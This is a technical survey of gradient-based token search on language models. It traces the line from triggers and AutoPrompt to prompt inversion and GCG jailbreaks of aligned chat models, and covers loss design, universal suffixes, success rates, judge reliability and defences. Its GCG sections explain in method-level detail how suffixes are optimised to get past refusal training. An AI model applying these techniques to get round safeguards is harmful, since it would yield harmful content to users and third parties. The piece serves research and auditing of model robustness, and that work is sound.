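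Jones and colleagues' algorithm, ARCA, takes the missing part directly from the model, which already computes the probability of every possible next token in one run. It estimates only the remaining part with gradients, averaging the estimates made at several random tokens instead of relying on the current one. Like the trigger search, it then computes the exact score for a shortlist.

In one test, Jones and colleagues fixed an output and searched for a prompt that makes a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 write it. The outputs were toxic comments of up to three tokens, or the names of the 100 US senators. They compared ARCA with AutoPrompt, a close descendant of the 2019 trigger search, and with GBDA, which optimises probabilities over tokens instead of the tokens themselves.

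| Output | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token toxic comments | 58% | 29% | 4% |
| Senators, any prompt | 72% | 58% | at most 5% |
| Senators, lower-case prompt | 55% | 30% | at most 5% |

The first row covers only comments for which at least one run of any method found a prompt. Across all three-token comments, every method failed more often than it succeeded. The output is fixed in these tests, so ARCA's advantage on toxic comments comes only from averaging the gradient estimates.

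The exact term matters when the search can also change the output. Jones and colleagues looked for prompts that contain no toxic words but lead to toxic outputs. ARCA found them reliably, while AutoPrompt never did. They judged toxicity word by word because the search could fool classifiers that score whole sentences. As a result, several of the prompts about celebrities read like the beginning of an accusation, even though each word alone seems harmless.

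Other prompts led to mistakes rather than toxic text. After "Oklahoma Senator", GPT-2 named John Cornyn, who represents Texas. These prompts are not universal triggers, since each leads to one particular output and nobody tested them with other text attached.

### From GPT-2 to later models

We can infer little about today's chat models from the success rates above. Developers trained GPT-2 and DialoGPT to continue text or conversation, but not to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who controls the whole prompt could therefore get toxic text from GPT-2 without a trigger, by writing a toxic sentence for it to continue. An attack on an aligned model must also overcome the model's tendency to refuse.

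A larger model alone did not remove the problem. The 2019 trigger made a GPT-2 three times the size write racist text, and a fifth of 100 toxic prompts that Jones and colleagues found on GPT-2 also made the much larger GPT-3 write toxic text. The prompts ARCA found on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, read more naturally than those it found on GPT-2, although the search did not reward natural wording.

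The search objective carries over to other models more directly than the success rates do. An attacker can try to raise the probability of a chosen text on any model whose gradients they can compute, and that text can be the opening of a compliant answer as well as a racist statement. For developers auditing a model, a failed search is weak evidence of safety. Jones and colleagues point out that it cannot certify that a model lacks a failure. In their results, AutoPrompt found no harmless prompts with toxic outputs in models where ARCA found many.

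## How did the same search become a way to write prompts?

A universal trigger pushes a model towards one answer whatever the input says. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) changed the loss so that the same search finds tokens that help a model give the correct answer. Eric Wallace and Sameer Singh worked on both this paper and the 2019 triggers. On a test of factual knowledge, BERT's accuracy rose from 31% with handwritten prompts to 43% with AutoPrompt, though some of that gain may come from steering BERT towards common answers.

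Shin and colleagues wanted to measure what a language model knows before anyone trains it for a task. Researchers often do this by training a small classifier on the model's internal vectors, but that classifier may learn the task itself. Asking the model to fill in a blank avoids this problem, but the answer depends heavily on the wording, so a bad prompt can hide knowledge the model has. A prompt's score is therefore a lower bound on what the model knows, and a better prompt raises that bound.

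### The same trigger, different answers

AutoPrompt adds the same trigger tokens to every input and leaves a blank for the model to fill. For the review "a real joy.", the prompt is the review, the trigger "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and the blank. Each label $y$ has a small set of label words $V_y$, and the label's probability is the sum of the probabilities the model gives to those words:

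$$p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) = \sum_{w \in V_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$$

The 2019 attack uses the same target label for every text and lowers the average loss for that label. AutoPrompt lowers the average of $-\log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$, where $y$ is the correct label of each text. Suppose half the reviews in a batch are positive. A trigger that always makes "positive" 99% probable has a loss of 0.01 on the positive reviews and 4.6 on the negative ones, or 2.3 on average. Giving each label 50% every time has a loss of only 0.69. To get below that, the search has to find tokens that make the model's prediction depend on the review.

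This works only if the labels are balanced. If 90% of the reviews are positive, a trigger that always makes "positive" 90% probable has an average loss of 0.33 without using the review. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that on unbalanced data their prompts often just make the most common label more probable.

The search works much as it did in 2019. The trigger starts as a row of blanks. AutoPrompt changes only one position per gradient, so its estimates do not become outdated as they can in the 2019 search. It tests the 10 to 100 shortlisted tokens on a different batch from the one used to compute the gradient. After each round, it measures the new prompt on held-out examples, and at the end it returns the best prompt from any round.

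AutoPrompt also chooses the label words, since a label like "entailment" has no obvious word. It first trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's internal vector at the blank. The model has an output embedding for each word, which it compares with this vector to compute the word's probability. AutoPrompt runs the classifier on these embeddings instead and keeps the words that score highest for each label. For RoBERTa, the positive words included "marvelous" and "philanthrop", and the negative words included "worse" and "incompetence". The method was meant to avoid training a classifier, but this one is used only to pick words.

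### Sentiment and entailment

Shin and colleagues tested the prompts on film reviews from SST and on SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. The table gives accuracy on SST and on a version of SICK with equal numbers of each label.

| Method | BERT, reviews | RoBERTa, reviews | BERT, entailment | RoBERTa, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 63.2% | 85.2% | | |
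| AutoPrompt | 82.3% | 91.4% | 55.4% | 69.3% |
| Classifier on the model's vectors | 83.4% | 88.8% | 49.5% | 49.4% |
| Model fine-tuned on the task | 93.5% | 96.7% | 84.0% | |

The comparison with handwritten prompts is uneven because Shin and colleagues wrote only one, "this movie was" followed by a blank, with one label word for each sentiment ("fantastic" and "terrible"). The search for the review prompts tried many settings and took two days on eight graphics processors. Much of its advantage may come from the label words rather than the trigger. Going from one label word to three raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about 10 points, more than the searched prompt's 6-point lead over the handwritten one, whereas the length of the trigger mattered little.

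AutoPrompt's entailment results depend on the mix of labels. In the original SICK, 56.7% of the pairs are neutral, and AutoPrompt scored only 62.3% with BERT and 65.0% with RoBERTa. On a version with only entailment and contradiction, it reached 87.3% with RoBERTa. Fine-tuned BERT scored 95.6% on that version, so RoBERTa with AutoPrompt made nearly three times as many errors, though Shin and colleagues call its result comparable.

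Both models were most precise on contradiction, whose label words included "Nobody" and "nor". The label words for entailment included "Agency" and fragments of words. Shin and colleagues suggest that prompts work better for concepts that ordinary words can express. On two further datasets, one for paraphrase and one for entailment, neither their handwritten prompts nor AutoPrompt did much better than chance.

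AutoPrompt also compares its prompts with fine-tuning on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. The published version of this experiment had a bug. In the corrected version, fine-tuning does better on film reviews, and AutoPrompt matches or beats it on entailment.

### Factual recall

The LAMA benchmark tests whether a model can fill in the blank in statements such as "Obama was born in ___". It covers 41 relations, such as place of birth and native language, with one handwritten prompt for each.

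Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, had already looked for better prompts without gradients. They took wording from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. Small changes in wording could change the model's prediction. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by" with Intel, but completed "DirectX is created by" with the correct answer, Microsoft.

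| Method | Correct first answers (BERT) |
|---|---|
| Always the relation's most common answer | 22.0% |
| Handwritten prompt | 31.1% |
| Best single mined or paraphrased prompt | 34.1% |
| Several such prompts combined | 39.6% |
| AutoPrompt, 5 tokens | 42.9% |
| AutoPrompt, 7 tokens | 43.3% |

AutoPrompt searched for a separate trigger for each relation, using up to 1,000 other facts. It helped most where the handwritten prompt was vague. For musical genre, the handwritten prompt put "plays" and "music" around the blank and was correct 0.75% of the time, while the trigger was correct 55.4% of the time. For "is the capital of", however, the handwritten prompt scored 73.9%, and AutoPrompt, which had only 310 facts to learn from, scored 40.2%.

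Some of the gain may come from triggers that favour common answers rather than from the model's knowledge. As Jiang and colleagues point out, more than half of the native-language answers are French, so a trigger that makes the model favour French would score well. Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and the answers themselves from the triggers, but other tokens can still make an answer more likely. A five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 30,000 can carry at most about 74 bits of information, which is far too little to store hundreds of facts but enough to favour a few common answers. On test facts from the same collection as the training facts, AutoPrompt's lead over the handwritten prompts grew from 12 points to 19, which is consistent with this explanation.

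Jiang and colleagues proposed a stricter score that gives each different answer to a relation equal weight, however common it is. Under this score, always guessing the most common answer gets only 2.2%. AutoPrompt's 43.3% does not use this weighting.

### Reading a fact from a sentence

In relation extraction, the prompt also contains a sentence that states the fact, and the model has to find the answer there. To check whether the models used the sentence or facts learned in training, Shin and colleagues replaced the answer with a random one and ran the search again on the altered sentences. For example, in a sentence about the birthplace of a Japanese actor, they changed "Yokohama" to "Yorkshire" and treated "Yorkshire" as the correct answer.

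| Model and prompt | True sentences | Altered sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model from 2017 | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| BERT, handwritten prompt | 69.1% | 28.0% |
| BERT, mined or paraphrased prompt | 76.6% | 30.8% |
| BERT, AutoPrompt | 90.7% | 56.4% |
| RoBERTa, AutoPrompt | 60.3% | 29.0% |

BERT's 33-point lead over the supervised model disappeared on the altered sentences, which means much of its accuracy had come from prior knowledge. With the trigger, BERT was still about twice as likely to take the answer from the sentence as it was with the other prompts.

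### Other ways to optimise tokens

AutoPrompt's trigger always consists of real tokens, and each step requires one run of the model per candidate. Other methods optimise something else and convert it to tokens at a different time.

| Method | What the search optimises | When it produces real tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | The tokens themselves | Throughout |
| Soft prompt | Embeddings | Never, or once at the end |
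| GBDA | Probabilities over tokens | At the end, by sampling |
| Step and jump | Embeddings | After every step |
| PEZ | A continuous copy of the prompt | Each time it runs the model, and at the end |
| RLPrompt | A small network that writes prompts | Throughout |

Ordinary gradient descent on the embeddings produces a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that need not match real tokens. Replacing each vector with its nearest token afterward usually ruins the prompt.

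Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, instead gave every vocabulary token a score at every position. Their method, GBDA, turns these scores into probabilities and gives the model a mixture of all the embeddings at each position, weighted by those probabilities. The danger is that a mixture may work when none of its tokens do. In the earlier example with a loss of $(x-1)^2 + y^2$, the words at $(0,0)$ and $(3,0)$ have losses of 1 and 4, but mixing two thirds of the first with one third of the second gives the point $(1,0)$, where the loss is 0.

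GBDA reduces this danger by making the mixtures resemble single tokens. If $\Theta_j$ is the score of token $j$ at some position, its weight in the mixture is

$$\tilde\pi_j = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_j + g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_v + g_v)/T\big)}$$

where each $g$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution. As the temperature $T$ falls towards 0, nearly all the weight goes to one token, and the noise makes that token a random draw from the probabilities. Some of the final texts still fail, so the attacker draws several and tests each on the model.

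GBDA cut the accuracy of a BERT-based news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%. It rewrites one text at a time, so it does not produce a prompt shared across texts. Extra loss terms keep the wording natural and the meaning similar. GBDA did poorly in Jones and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, where the attacker needed the model to produce one exact output.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) improved the step-and-jump method, which gets stuck when its steps are short. The paper's method, PEZ, keeps a continuous copy of the prompt. At each iteration, PEZ finds the tokens nearest to the copy, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies that gradient to the copy, so small steps add up.

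In the same example, with a step size of 0.1, the ordinary method never leaves $(0,0)$. The PEZ copy moves to $(0.2,0)$, then $(0.4,0)$, then $(0.6,0)$, where the nearest word is A at $(1,0)$. The gradient at A is zero, so the search stops with A as its word and a loss of 0.

Wen and colleagues first used PEZ to describe pictures. They searched for eight tokens whose vector in CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space, was close to that of a target image, then gave the tokens to an image generator. On one dataset, the new images resembled the originals about as closely as those from a tool that used a captioning model, a bank of keywords and about 77 tokens (similarity scores of 0.697 and 0.707). One PEZ prompt made the image service Midjourney reproduce a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, although it had banned the word "Afghan".

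On film reviews, PEZ and the step-and-jump method both scored about 88% on GPT-2 Large, compared with 80.8% without a prompt and 93.4% for a soft prompt. PEZ clearly led only when Wen and colleagues moved the prompts to other models, scoring 72.4% against 65.3% on the largest. They label the step-and-jump method AutoPrompt, but it omits AutoPrompt's check of candidates with the true loss, so the comparison does not show that PEZ beats the original AutoPrompt.

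When a model's gradients are unavailable, the search has to rely on the model's outputs. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour according to a reward. They added a small trainable layer to a frozen language model so that the model wrote prompts token by token. The model that performed the task tried each prompt, and the result determined the reward. After training, they kept the prompt and discarded the layer.

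Deng and colleagues warn that a search for prompts may settle on an adversarial trigger if the reward is simply the probability of the correct label. On balanced data, a prompt that always makes the model answer "positive" would earn an average of 0.5, as much as one that leaves the model undecided. They instead rewarded the gap between the probability of the correct label and that of the most likely wrong label, with a large bonus for correct answers.

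With 16 training examples per label, RLPrompt averaged 75.8% accuracy over seven classification datasets, compared with 68.6% for handwritten prompts and 56.7% for AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt scored 75.0% on film reviews in this comparison and 91.4% in Shin and colleagues' test with the full training set, so it seems to need far more data. RLPrompt's best prompts were mostly gibberish too, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" for changing the sentiment of a sentence. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) groups RLPrompt with several other methods based on reinforcement learning, including TEMPERA, which edits the prompt separately for each input, so its prompts are not universal.

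### Finding what activates an internal feature

Token search can also target a model's internal activations, the vectors it computes while processing text, instead of its output. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites one of these vectors as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction, or feature, ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as text about magnets. Researchers usually identify a feature by running the model on a large body of text and reading the passages that activate the feature most. But if two things always occur together in that text, researchers cannot tell which one the feature responds to.

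ADAPT (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) searches for a short prompt that activates a given feature as strongly as possible. It starts with a beam search, then mixes token swaps chosen by gradient with swaps to which the model assigns high probability. In tests on 486 features of a small Gemma 2 model, ADAPT activated the feature more strongly than GCG on 70.4% of them and more strongly than BEAST, a beam search without gradients, on 84.0%. It also beat EPO, an earlier method for the same purpose that rewards natural wording, on 78.6%.

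Three people, one of them an author, rated how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to. They rated ADAPT's prompts highest. GCG prompts that activated a feature more strongly tended to be clearer (a correlation of 0.645), while rewarding natural wording did not help. When Cardoso and colleagues searched for a prompt to activate both a feature for Marvel films and one for magnets, the result included "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark.

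### Recovering a prompt from the output

An attacker can use any prompt that produces the output they want. In prompt inversion, only the original prompt will do, because the purpose is to find out what someone typed. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, looked for it by minimising the difference between the model's probabilities after a candidate prompt $x'$ and after the original $x$:

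$$\Phi = \sum_{i} d\big(p(\cdot \mid x', y_{<i}),\; p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the output tokens before position $i$, and $d$ is a measure of distance. The original prompt gives 0, and in their experiments no other prompt did. Their method, SODA, optimises mixtures of tokens much as GBDA does, but without the noise. After every step it takes the highest-scoring tokens and checks whether they give 0.

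They tested SODA on a language model with 33 million parameters, using random prompts of one to ten tokens. The first column of figures is for a searcher who can see all the probabilities for one output token, and the second is for one who can see only the text of 25 output tokens.

| Method | Exact recovery, probabilities | Exact recovery, text only |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
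| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |

Many prompts can lead to the same text, so the text alone rarely identifies the right one. Mixing tokens does not fully explain SODA's lead. Recovery fell to 23.4% without its other changes, which include shrinking the scores at every step and periodically restarting the optimiser.

SODA recovered every prompt of up to three tokens but only 13.6% of those with ten, and none of that length on a model with 3 billion parameters. It did better on prompts from children's stories like those the small model was trained on, recovering 95.7%. In a test on longer texts containing private details, it recovered 139 private tokens, less than 1% of the total, but no complete prompts. It needs the model's weights and the length of the prompt, and a failed search does not rule out that such a prompt exists. Skapars and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly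 to developers who audit their own models. In one such test, it recovered six of the secret phrases that someone had trained a model to respond to.

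## How did the search lead to jailbreaks of aligned language models?

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the AutoPrompt search to find jailbreaks, inputs that get past an aligned model's refusal training. One suffix from the new search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), made Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with 84% of harmful requests not used in the search, compared with 35% for an AutoPrompt suffix. Tests from 2025 and 2026 report success rates from 4% to 94%, depending on the model, the length of the search and how researchers judge success.

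### Making a refusing model agree

An aligned chat model usually refuses harmful requests. An attacker controls only part of what the model reads, because chat software puts the user's message after the developer's instructions and adds markers around it. In a GCG attack, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and appends a fixed sequence of tokens, called the suffix, to it. A universal suffix is meant to work with any request.

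Adding a trigger to a classifier's input can change the correct answer, as "nobody" can in entailment. Jailbreaks avoid this problem. Zou and colleagues point out that no added text should get an aligned model to produce harmful content, so a model that complies has failed, whatever the suffix means.

The attacker also needs a text for the search to aim at. A complete harmful answer is a poor choice, because the model could comply in many other words and an answer to one request does not fit the next. Zou and colleagues chose the beginning of the reply instead, a short phrase that agrees to help and repeats the request. They reasoned that a model that has begun by agreeing will usually go on to answer. If $x$ is the request, $a$ the suffix and $t_1, \dots, t_H$ the tokens of the opening, the loss is

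$$L(x, a) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, a, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The loss here is the cross-entropy of the opening of a compliant reply. The loss that Wallace and colleagues used for GPT-2 would probably work less well for this purpose, because it favours tokens that are already probable, and a model about to refuse assigns almost no probability to the first word of such a reply.

The target opening repeats the request so that the model agrees to what the user asked. A search aimed only at the first word would be simpler, but it could find a suffix that makes the model drop the request and agree to something harmless.

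### One position or all of them

At each position of the suffix, GCG uses the gradient with respect to the one-hot token vector to shortlist the $k$ tokens with the best first-order estimates, then computes the true loss for candidate swaps. AutoPrompt also shortlists and checks tokens this way, but the two searches differ in the positions they consider.

| Search | Swaps it tests with the true loss | Position it changes |
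|---|---|---|
| 2019 trigger search | Every candidate at each position | All of them in turn, from left to right |
| AutoPrompt | Candidates at one position | The one it chose in advance |
| GCG | A random sample of candidates from all positions | The one with the best swap in the sample |

In the 2023 experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens and each position had 256 candidates, which makes 5,120 possible swaps. GCG tested 512 of them at each step and made the swap that gave the lowest loss. AutoPrompt chooses one position at each step, so it makes little progress when no swap there helps much. If the best swaps at three positions would lower the loss by 0.02, 0.1 and 0.6, choosing a position at random would lower it by 0.24 on average, while comparing all three would lower it by 0.6. GCG can still miss the best swap because it tests only a tenth of the possible swaps.

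Zou and colleagues call the change "seemingly minor" but credit it for GCG's better results, because the two searches had the same loss, suffix length, number of candidates per position, number of steps and number of model runs per step. The equal number of runs slightly favours GCG, because AutoPrompt searches only one position at each step. With these settings it has only 256 different swaps to test, so at least half of its 512 runs must repeat a swap. GCG can test up to twice as many different swaps in the same number of runs, which may explain some of its advantage.

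### One suffix for many requests

To make a suffix universal, Zou and colleagues added up the losses over $m$ requests:

$$\min_{a} \; \sum_{j=1}^{m} L_j(x_j, a)$$

Each $L_j$ has its own target opening, because the opening repeats the request. Suppose the search uses four requests and considers two swaps. The first swap lowers the loss on the first request by 2 and raises it on the other three by 1 each, so the sum rises by 1. The second lowers the loss on every request by 0.3, so the sum falls by 1.2. The search picks the second swap, although it lowers the loss on the first request by much less.

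As in the 2019 search, Zou and colleagues combine the gradients from all the requests to get one shortlist per position. They first limit each gradient's length to 1 so that a single request with a very steep loss doesn't determine the shortlist. They also found that the search works better if it starts with one request and adds another only when the suffix succeeds on all the earlier ones.

The same sum can include several models. The gradients have one entry for each token in the vocabulary, so they can be added across models that split text into the same tokens. A method that optimises embeddings can't combine models this way, because each model has its own embeddings. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, a chat model trained on replies from ChatGPT, and in one run added two more models. They hoped these suffixes would depend less on any one model, and also tried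 them on closed models such as GPT-4, where success varied widely.

Searching for a universal suffix takes much more computation. With 25 requests and one model, testing 512 swaps takes 12,800 model runs per step. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe optimising on several requests as the standard but computationally intensive way to make a suffix more universal.

### The 2023 comparison

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. An attack succeeded if the model wrote the exact string or made a reasonable attempt to comply with the request. They attacked Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat with GCG and three earlier methods: AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA. The table gives attack success rates. The first two columns of figures are for attacks that ran a new search for each of 100 strings or requests, and the last two are for attacks that used one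 universal suffix.

| Model and method | Exact string | Single request | 25 requests used in the search | 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna, PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna, AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna, GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2, GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2, PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2, AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
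| Llama-2, GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

On Vicuna, AutoPrompt did as well as GCG on new requests. AutoPrompt used GCG's loss and universal objective in this test, so those two parts of the method were enough to break a weakly defended model. GCG's position rule mattered on the harder tasks, which were making a model write an exact string and getting Llama-2 to comply.

The universal results on Llama-2 are less certain than they appear in the table, because each method's figures come from a single suffix, and another run of either search might have found a better or worse one. The suffix optimised for 25 requests succeeded more often than suffixes optimised separately for each request (88% against 56%), which Zou and colleagues do not explain. One possible explanation is that a search on a single request finds a suffix that makes the target opening more probable but does not weaken refusal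 in general.

*Claudini* (2026) provides a separate check of the position rule. It compared 33 search methods under the same compute budget on a task where a 15-token input had to make a model write ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so the task measures only how well a method lowers the loss. The table gives the average loss over five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

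| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| PEZ | 11.21 |
| GBDA | 11.01 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 |
| 2019 trigger search | 8.23 |
| ARCA | 7.11 |
| GCG | 4.43 |
| Best published descendant of GCG | 3.23 |
| GCG with tuned settings | 3.26 |

GCG had a lower loss than AutoPrompt and the 2019 search on all five models. After the researchers tuned GCG's settings on one of the models, its average loss matched that of the best untuned descendant, so some of the gains claimed for newer methods may come from better settings. The descendants still have an advantage, since the best of them reached a loss of 2.51 when the researchers tuned it too.

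### How the judge changes the result

It is easy to check whether a model produced an exact string, but harder to judge whether its reply to a harmful request is harmful. Many studies of GCG count an attack as successful if the reply contains no standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared six automatic judges. The rule from the GCG paper had an agreement score of around 80%, against 88% for GPT-4, which came close to the score for human annotators. The rule also labelled 23% of harmless replies as jailbreaks, and at that rate an attack that never worked would appear to succeed 23% of the time.

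Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, evaluated the same attacks with both kinds of judge. They used requests from AdvBench and a set of harmful coding requests written by GPT-4o, which was also the stricter judge.

| Model | AdvBench, phrase rule | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding, phrase rule | Coding, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
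| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | | 4.0% | | 12.3% |

Changing the judge alone lowered the AdvBench rates by about 30 points on the two small models. Tan and colleagues give no figures under the phrase rule for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers, because the model rarely uses the standard refusal phrases. They conclude that coding requests are easier to attack on every model, but on Qwen the difference is within the variation between runs.

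A model can avoid every refusal phrase and still not help the attacker. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a universal GCG attack on two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both agreed to help, then wrote about unrelated subjects such as fitness tips. Zou and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making the opening of the target reply repeat the request. A judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 gave these replies an average score below 0.05. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack scored 0.29 on the 25 requests used in the search and 0.28 on new ones, so its limited effect carried over almost unchanged.

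Judges based on language models make mistakes as well. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 replies that one such judge had flagged as harmful. The replies came from five kinds of attack, including GCG, on four models. The labellers rated only 1,437 of them harmful, which is 22%, although the paper prints 78%. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance on average.

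The paper corrects a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. For example, a rate of 60% with a precision of one half becomes 30%. On one model, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request went from the highest success rate to the lowest after this correction. That attack gives the judge many chances to make a mistake, whereas an ordinary GCG test usually judges one reply per request.

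The researchers labelled only replies that a judge had already flagged, which excluded the obvious refusals that any judge would get right, so these results don't show that automatic judges are useless in general. The study also didn't test GPT-4 or GPT-4o, the judges in the most recent GCG experiments, so their error rates on flagged replies remain uncertain.

### Results on newer models

*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) ran GCG separately for each of 100 AdvBench requests on five chat models and used GPT-4 to judge the results. It also tested a version that puts the optimised tokens before the request.

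| Model | Tokens after the request | Tokens before the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 11% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 60% |
| Vicuna-7B | 91% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 71% |

The figures for Vicuna and Llama-2 are lower than in 2023, when GCG succeeded on 99% and 56% of single requests. The judge, the sample of requests and the version of Vicuna all differ, so the drop does not show that the attack has become weaker.

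Neither placement is always better. Eddoubi and colleagues also tried the same tokens at both ends of the request and counted an attack as successful if it worked in either place. For tokens optimised to go before the request, this raised the success rate from 83% to 99% on Vicuna and from 71% to 80% on Mistral. Testing only one placement can therefore make a model look safer than it is, though some increase is inevitable when an attack gets a second attempt.

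Placement also mattered in *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026), which attacked LLaDA, a model that fills in its whole reply over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Adversarial tokens worked substantially better before the request than after it. In 11% of the attacks with tokens before the request, the search found a successful prompt but returned a different one that failed. The loss measures how probable the target opening is, so the prompt with the lowest loss is not always one that works.

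Tan and colleagues conclude from their three models that larger models resist GCG better. But the models come from different developers who trained them differently, so size may not be the cause. In Eddoubi and colleagues' experiments, five models of about the same size ranged from 11% to 94%, which suggests that training explains the difference.

The 4% success rate on GPT-OSS-20B may also reflect a short search. Tan and colleagues tested 100 swaps in each of 200 steps, or 20,000 in total, while Zou and colleagues tested 512 in each of 500 steps, or 256,000. Each test takes more compute on a larger model, so a study with a fixed amount of compute will tend to find large models harder to attack. Tan and colleagues tried to compensate by sometimes accepting a slightly worse suffix, which can free a search that is stuck. This brought no clear gain on Llama-3.2-1B when GPT-4o was the judge.

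A 2023 competition shows how much GCG's settings can matter. Its organisers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to write particular strings after secret phrases, and entrants looked for inputs that would produce those strings. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports how closely the model's output matched the target on a scale from 0 to 1. The public GCG code scored 0.068, and the winning team's version of GCG scored 0.987. The task did not involve refusals, but it shows that a weak result with GCG's default settings can reflect the search more than the model.

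All these direct attacks need the model's gradients, so they cover only models with public weights. The newest model in the two tables, GPT-OSS-20B, dates from August 2025. The attacks give no direct evidence about the closed frontier models of late 2026.

### Training models to resist

A common explanation for why GCG works is that safety training is shallow, meaning it mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces this to training, where the gradient concentrates on the early tokens and the model learns little about refusing later on. If so, an attacker who gets past the opening meets little further resistance. But an agreeing opening is not always enough. The two Qwen2.5 models agreed to help and then wrote about something harmless.

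The most direct response is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse the requests that got through. Zou and colleagues left open whether this would work for language models. It is still the most effective defence in image recognition, but it makes models less accurate on ordinary images. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* adds that it is hard to scale to large language models and generalises poorly to kinds of attack absent from the training. For example, the algorithms that AI agents wrote for *Claudini* beat every earlier method against an adversarially trained model.

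The way researchers test a training method also affects how resistant the model looks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares models trained on pairs of better and worse answers. It attacks them with GCG suffixes optimised on the original model, before this training, while three other attacks run a new search on each trained model. A model that resists the old suffixes may still be vulnerable to a new search, so resisting them is weaker evidence of safety. The GCG test covers 398 requests, compared with 40 for the other attacks, because the researchers need to run its computationally demanding search only once per request.

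Developers can also change a trained model's weights directly or filter out improbable text before it reaches the model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* tested the first approach by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, which means removing some of its weights. Pruning reduced the universal GCG attack's harmfulness score on new requests from 0.28 to 0.002.

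## How well does the gradient predict the effect of a token swap?

The gradient predicts the effect of any single swap badly, but it is good at narrowing the vocabulary to a shortlist worth testing. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, measured this in an attack on search systems. The swap with the best first-order estimate was actually the best swap only 9% of the time, though a random guess from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens would be right once in 30,000 tries.

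### The remainder

Let $d = e_w - e_c$ be the move from the current token's embedding to the new one, and $g$ the gradient at the current embedding. The exact change in loss is the first-order estimate plus a remainder $R$:

$$L(e_w) - L(e_c) = d^\top g + R, \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H\, d$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes. For a smooth loss, the formula is exact if $H$ is evaluated at a particular point on the line segment between the two embeddings, but the attacker doesn't know which one.

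In the earlier example with loss $(x-1)^2 + y^2$, the remainder is +1 for word A, +9 for word B and +0.5 for word C. Word B is 3 units away, and the slope along the path to it starts at −2, reaches +1 halfway and ends at +4. The average slope is +1, so the loss rises by 3. The estimate applies the starting slope to the whole distance, so it predicts a fall of 6.

The remainder is often large because embeddings lie far apart. The estimate grows in proportion to the distance, while the remainder grows roughly with its square. Moving only a tenth of the way to B gives an estimate of −0.6 and a remainder of only +0.09, but no word in the vocabulary has its embedding there. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the embeddings of unrelated words tend to be nearly perpendicular. If each has length 1, they are about 1.4 apart, so a swap moves the embedding further than setting it to zero would.

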